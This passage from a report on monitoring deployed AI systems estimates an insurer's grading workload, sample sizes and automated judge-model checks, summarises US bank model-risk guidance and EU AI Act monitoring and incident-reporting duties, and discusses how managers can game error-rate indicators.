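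The result depends heavily on the assumption that checking an output takes five minutes. A claim file might take 15, and if outputs from all eight of the riskiest systems took that long, the total would rise from 400 hours to 933, or more than six staff. Checking 400 outputs a month from each of these systems may also be too few. The control charts for the claims assistant used 200 refusals a week, which is about 870 a month. The insurer should first decide how large an increase in errors it needs to notice, and how soon, and then calculate the sample size.

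The insurer also needs a full-time analyst, half a post for the inventory and a second grader for one output in ten, which raises its staffing from three to about four and a half. Rao and colleagues cite a warning that human labour is often a hidden cost of AI systems, which an organisation misses if it tracks only computing costs. One participant in their workshops thought that monitoring must either become cheap enough to be practical or companies must be willing to pay more for it.

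### Small organisations, shared services and automated grading

A firm with two AI systems can review 50 outputs a month from each in just over eight hours. If a system produces only 30 outputs a month, the firm can grade all of them instead of a sample. Independent grading is harder to arrange, because the person who chose the tool may be the only one who understands it. Two firms could grade each other's samples if they can protect their customers' privacy.

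Small organisations can detect faults sooner by pooling their results through a shared service. If five small insurers use the same claims assistant and each grades 80 outputs a month, their combined 400 are enough to notice a fault in the product about as quickly as a large insurer would. A fault that affects only one of them, such as poor results on coastal storm damage, can be detected only in that insurer's own 80 outputs, so the service should report each member's rate as well as the combined rate.

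Automated grading can cut the cost of finding errors. Take a judge model that flags 80% of wrong outputs and passes 96% of sound ones, as in the earlier example, and let it read 400 outputs a month from each of the 32 lower-risk systems. With a 2% error rate:

| | Reading only what the judge flags | Reading 50 random outputs per system |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs people read each month | About 707 | 1,600 |
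| Hours | 59 | 133 |
| Errors found | About 205 | About 32 |

The insurer still needs the random sample to estimate the failure rate. It could halve that sample and use the time saved to check the flags, but it would then take even longer to notice changes in the failure rate. The 59 hours also don't include testing the judge on each of the 32 systems. Rao and colleagues list how to balance automated monitoring with human checks among their open questions.

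### What bank regulators expect

Banks relied on models for decisions about credit and fraud long before generative AI. In April 2011, US regulators issued guidance (known by its Federal Reserve number, SR 11-7) on managing the risk that a bank makes bad decisions because of a model. According to Solozobov, banks had to keep monitoring their models' performance and validate outputs against actual outcomes. He points out that neither this guidance nor the EU's AI Act specifies how to do this when outcomes are not yet available.

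On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) replaced SR 11-7. Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) lists other documents the agencies withdrew at the same time, including a 1997 bulletin on credit scoring and a 2021 statement on models used against money laundering.

The revised guidance keeps the main practices:

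- Validation normally comes before a model's first use. If a bank can't wait, it should consider limiting the model's use or monitoring it more closely.
- Outcomes analysis compares the model's outputs with what really happened. If the differences persist beyond the bank's own thresholds, it may need to adjust or rebuild the model.
- Ongoing monitoring checks whether the model still works as products, customers and markets change.
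- Bought models need the same attention, even when the supplier withholds the code or data.

A bank may only need to identify the models it considers immaterial, monitor their performance and watch for conditions that would make them material. This is close to our split between eight systems and 32. The guidance also distinguishes validation from internal audit. Auditors generally assess whether the validation is rigorous rather than repeat it, which keeps the cost of the audit down.

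Failure to follow the guidance "will not result in supervisory criticism", but regulators can still act against illegal or unsafe practices that stem from poor model risk management. The guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. According to the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell, the Federal Reserve and the OCC set no size threshold for the original guidance, and the FDIC set one of $1 billion.

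Generative AI and AI agents are outside its scope because the regulators consider them new and fast-changing. The detailed principles therefore cover a bank's statistical credit score but not a chatbot that drafts the reasons for refusing a loan. Sullivan & Cromwell note that banks' general duties to manage risk still apply to such tools, and that the regulators plan to ask for information on how banks use them.

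In November 2026 the OCC partly filled the gap with a framework for examiners, which Newsroom America reports does not set new expectations for banks. The OCC suggests stronger controls where a failure would do more damage, however simple the technology. A basic rules-based agent that can move money may be riskier than an advanced model that only helps with internal drafts. Ranking systems by potential damage is better than ranking them by technical complexity, and an insurer could use this method to choose its eight systems.

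Banks don't necessarily follow such guidance closely, and years of supervision don't guarantee good practice. The Australian regulator APRA, for example, found gaps in AI contracts at firms it supervises closely.

### What the EU's AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 places binding duties on suppliers and deployers of systems classed as high-risk, including many used in hiring, education and law enforcement. Our claims assistant would probably fall outside this class, because the Act's entry on insurance covers risk assessment and pricing for life and health policies.

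Article 72 of the EU AI Act requires suppliers to collect and analyse data on a high-risk system's performance throughout its life, following a written plan. Article 26 requires deployers to monitor the system according to the supplier's instructions and keep the logs they control for at least six months. If deployers have reason to think the system poses a risk, they must suspend its use and inform the supplier and the authorities.

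Article 73 covers serious incidents, such as a death, serious damage to someone's health or property, or a breach of fundamental rights. The supplier must report as soon as it establishes that the system caused the incident or probably did. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* gives these outer limits, counted from when the supplier or, where applicable, the deployer becomes aware of the incident:

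| Event | Latest report |
|---|---|
| Serious incident in general | 15 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Widespread breach of the law, or serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |

The first report may be incomplete. The supplier must then investigate, and must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could hide the cause. According to the law firm Freshfields, a deployer that can't reach the supplier, for example because it gets no answer within 24 hours, takes over the supplier's duties. Deployers therefore need their own logs and someone able to write such a report.

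As in the US veterans' health service, people will report an AI incident only if they realise that AI was involved. The reporting duty will therefore work only as well as the monitoring required by Articles 26 and 72.

### When the EU duties apply

In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* postponed much of this, mainly because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready.

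| Duty | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Deployers' duties (Article 26), for listed uses such as hiring | 2 December 2027 |
| Deployers' duties (Article 26), for AI in regulated products | 2 August 2028 |
| Monitoring and incident reporting by suppliers (Articles 72 and 73) | Unclear: 2 August 2026, or the same two dates as above |

The last row is unclear because the amendment postpones three sections of the Act, none of which contains Article 72 or 73. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation, lists both articles as applicable since 2 August 2026 for AI in regulated products, but the *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence* from Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, give the later dates for incident reporting.

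The later dates make more sense, because the rules that define a high-risk system are among the postponed sections. Until those rules apply, it is hard to say which suppliers would have to report. But the amendment doesn't settle which dates apply, so a supplier with a serious incident today would be safer reporting it.

The Act will cover a system that was on the market before the relevant date only if its design later changes significantly, so many systems already in use will not be covered. However, suppliers and deployers of high-risk systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design does not change.

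The amendment also drops the plan for a compulsory monitoring template. The European Commission must instead publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027, three months before the first deployers' duties begin. The lawmakers wanted suppliers to be able to fit monitoring to their own organisation. But two suppliers of hiring tools may then measure different things, which makes it harder for an authority or a buyer to compare them.

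Deployers may now use sensitive data such as ethnicity to look for bias, under strict conditions and if other data won't do. This should make measurement easier and could help a lot, since missing data on sex and race made many of New York's hiring audits hard to interpret. But the new provision doesn't require anyone to look for bias.

The bank guidance is more specific about independent review and comparison with outcomes, while the AI Act has legal force and covers generative AI in high-risk uses. A deployer can follow both, and can apply the banks' practices to its generative systems now, without waiting for December 2027.

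### When measurement becomes paperwork or a target

Critics of compulsory measurement say it turns into paperwork. New York's hiring law is a good example, since one auditor met its requirements with randomly generated scores. A participant in the NIST workshops asked how anyone can trust internal compliance monitoring "when there are many compliance failures".

Rules can reduce the problem by requiring results that an outsider can reproduce. Suppose the smaller insurer reports that 1.5% of its assistant's refusals are wrong. An outside reviewer draws 200 refusals at random from the full log, grades them and finds 12 wrong, or 6%. If the insurer's figure were right, a sample of 200 would contain 12 or more wrong refusals less than once in 10,000 times. Either the insurer's graders are too lenient or its sample wasn't random.

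Regrading 100 outputs a year from each of the eight riskiest systems would add about 67 hours to the 4,800 the insurer already spends on grading each year. The reviewer has to choose the cases herself. A reviewer who depends on the insurer for next year's contract also has a reason to grade leniently. A regulator could reduce that pressure by assigning the reviewers.

The other common objection is Goodhart's law, which participants in the NIST workshops also raised. When people are under pressure to improve an indicator, it tends to stop being a good guide to what it is meant to measure.

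Suppose the head of claims gets a bonus if fewer than 2% of recommended refusals are wrong. Each month, 40 of 1,000 are wrong, or 4%. She has the assistant reconfigured so that 300 doubtful cases, including 30 of the wrong ones, become recommendations to investigate. Now 10 of 700 refusals are wrong, or 1.4%, and she gets her bonus. Some of the improvement is real, because an investigation is better for the customer than a refusal. But 30 people with valid claims may now wait weeks for their money, and the error rate no longer includes them.

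The insurer can make the indicator harder to game by pairing it with another that gets worse under the obvious trick, such as the share of valid claims paid within 30 days. It can also draw a new random sample every month and keep the selection secret until the assistant has produced its outputs, so that nobody can prepare those cases. Some of the secondary indicators can rotate, but the main one should stay the same from year to year, because a measure that changes every quarter can't show a trend.

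Rotating the sample wouldn't have exposed the reconfiguration, because every refusal in the new sample would be genuine. An outside reviewer who looked only at refusals would have missed it too. To catch it, the reviewer would have to sample from all valid claims and find out what happened to each customer. The insurer should also avoid tying the head of claims' pay to the wrong-refusal rate, because she has to act when the rate rises.
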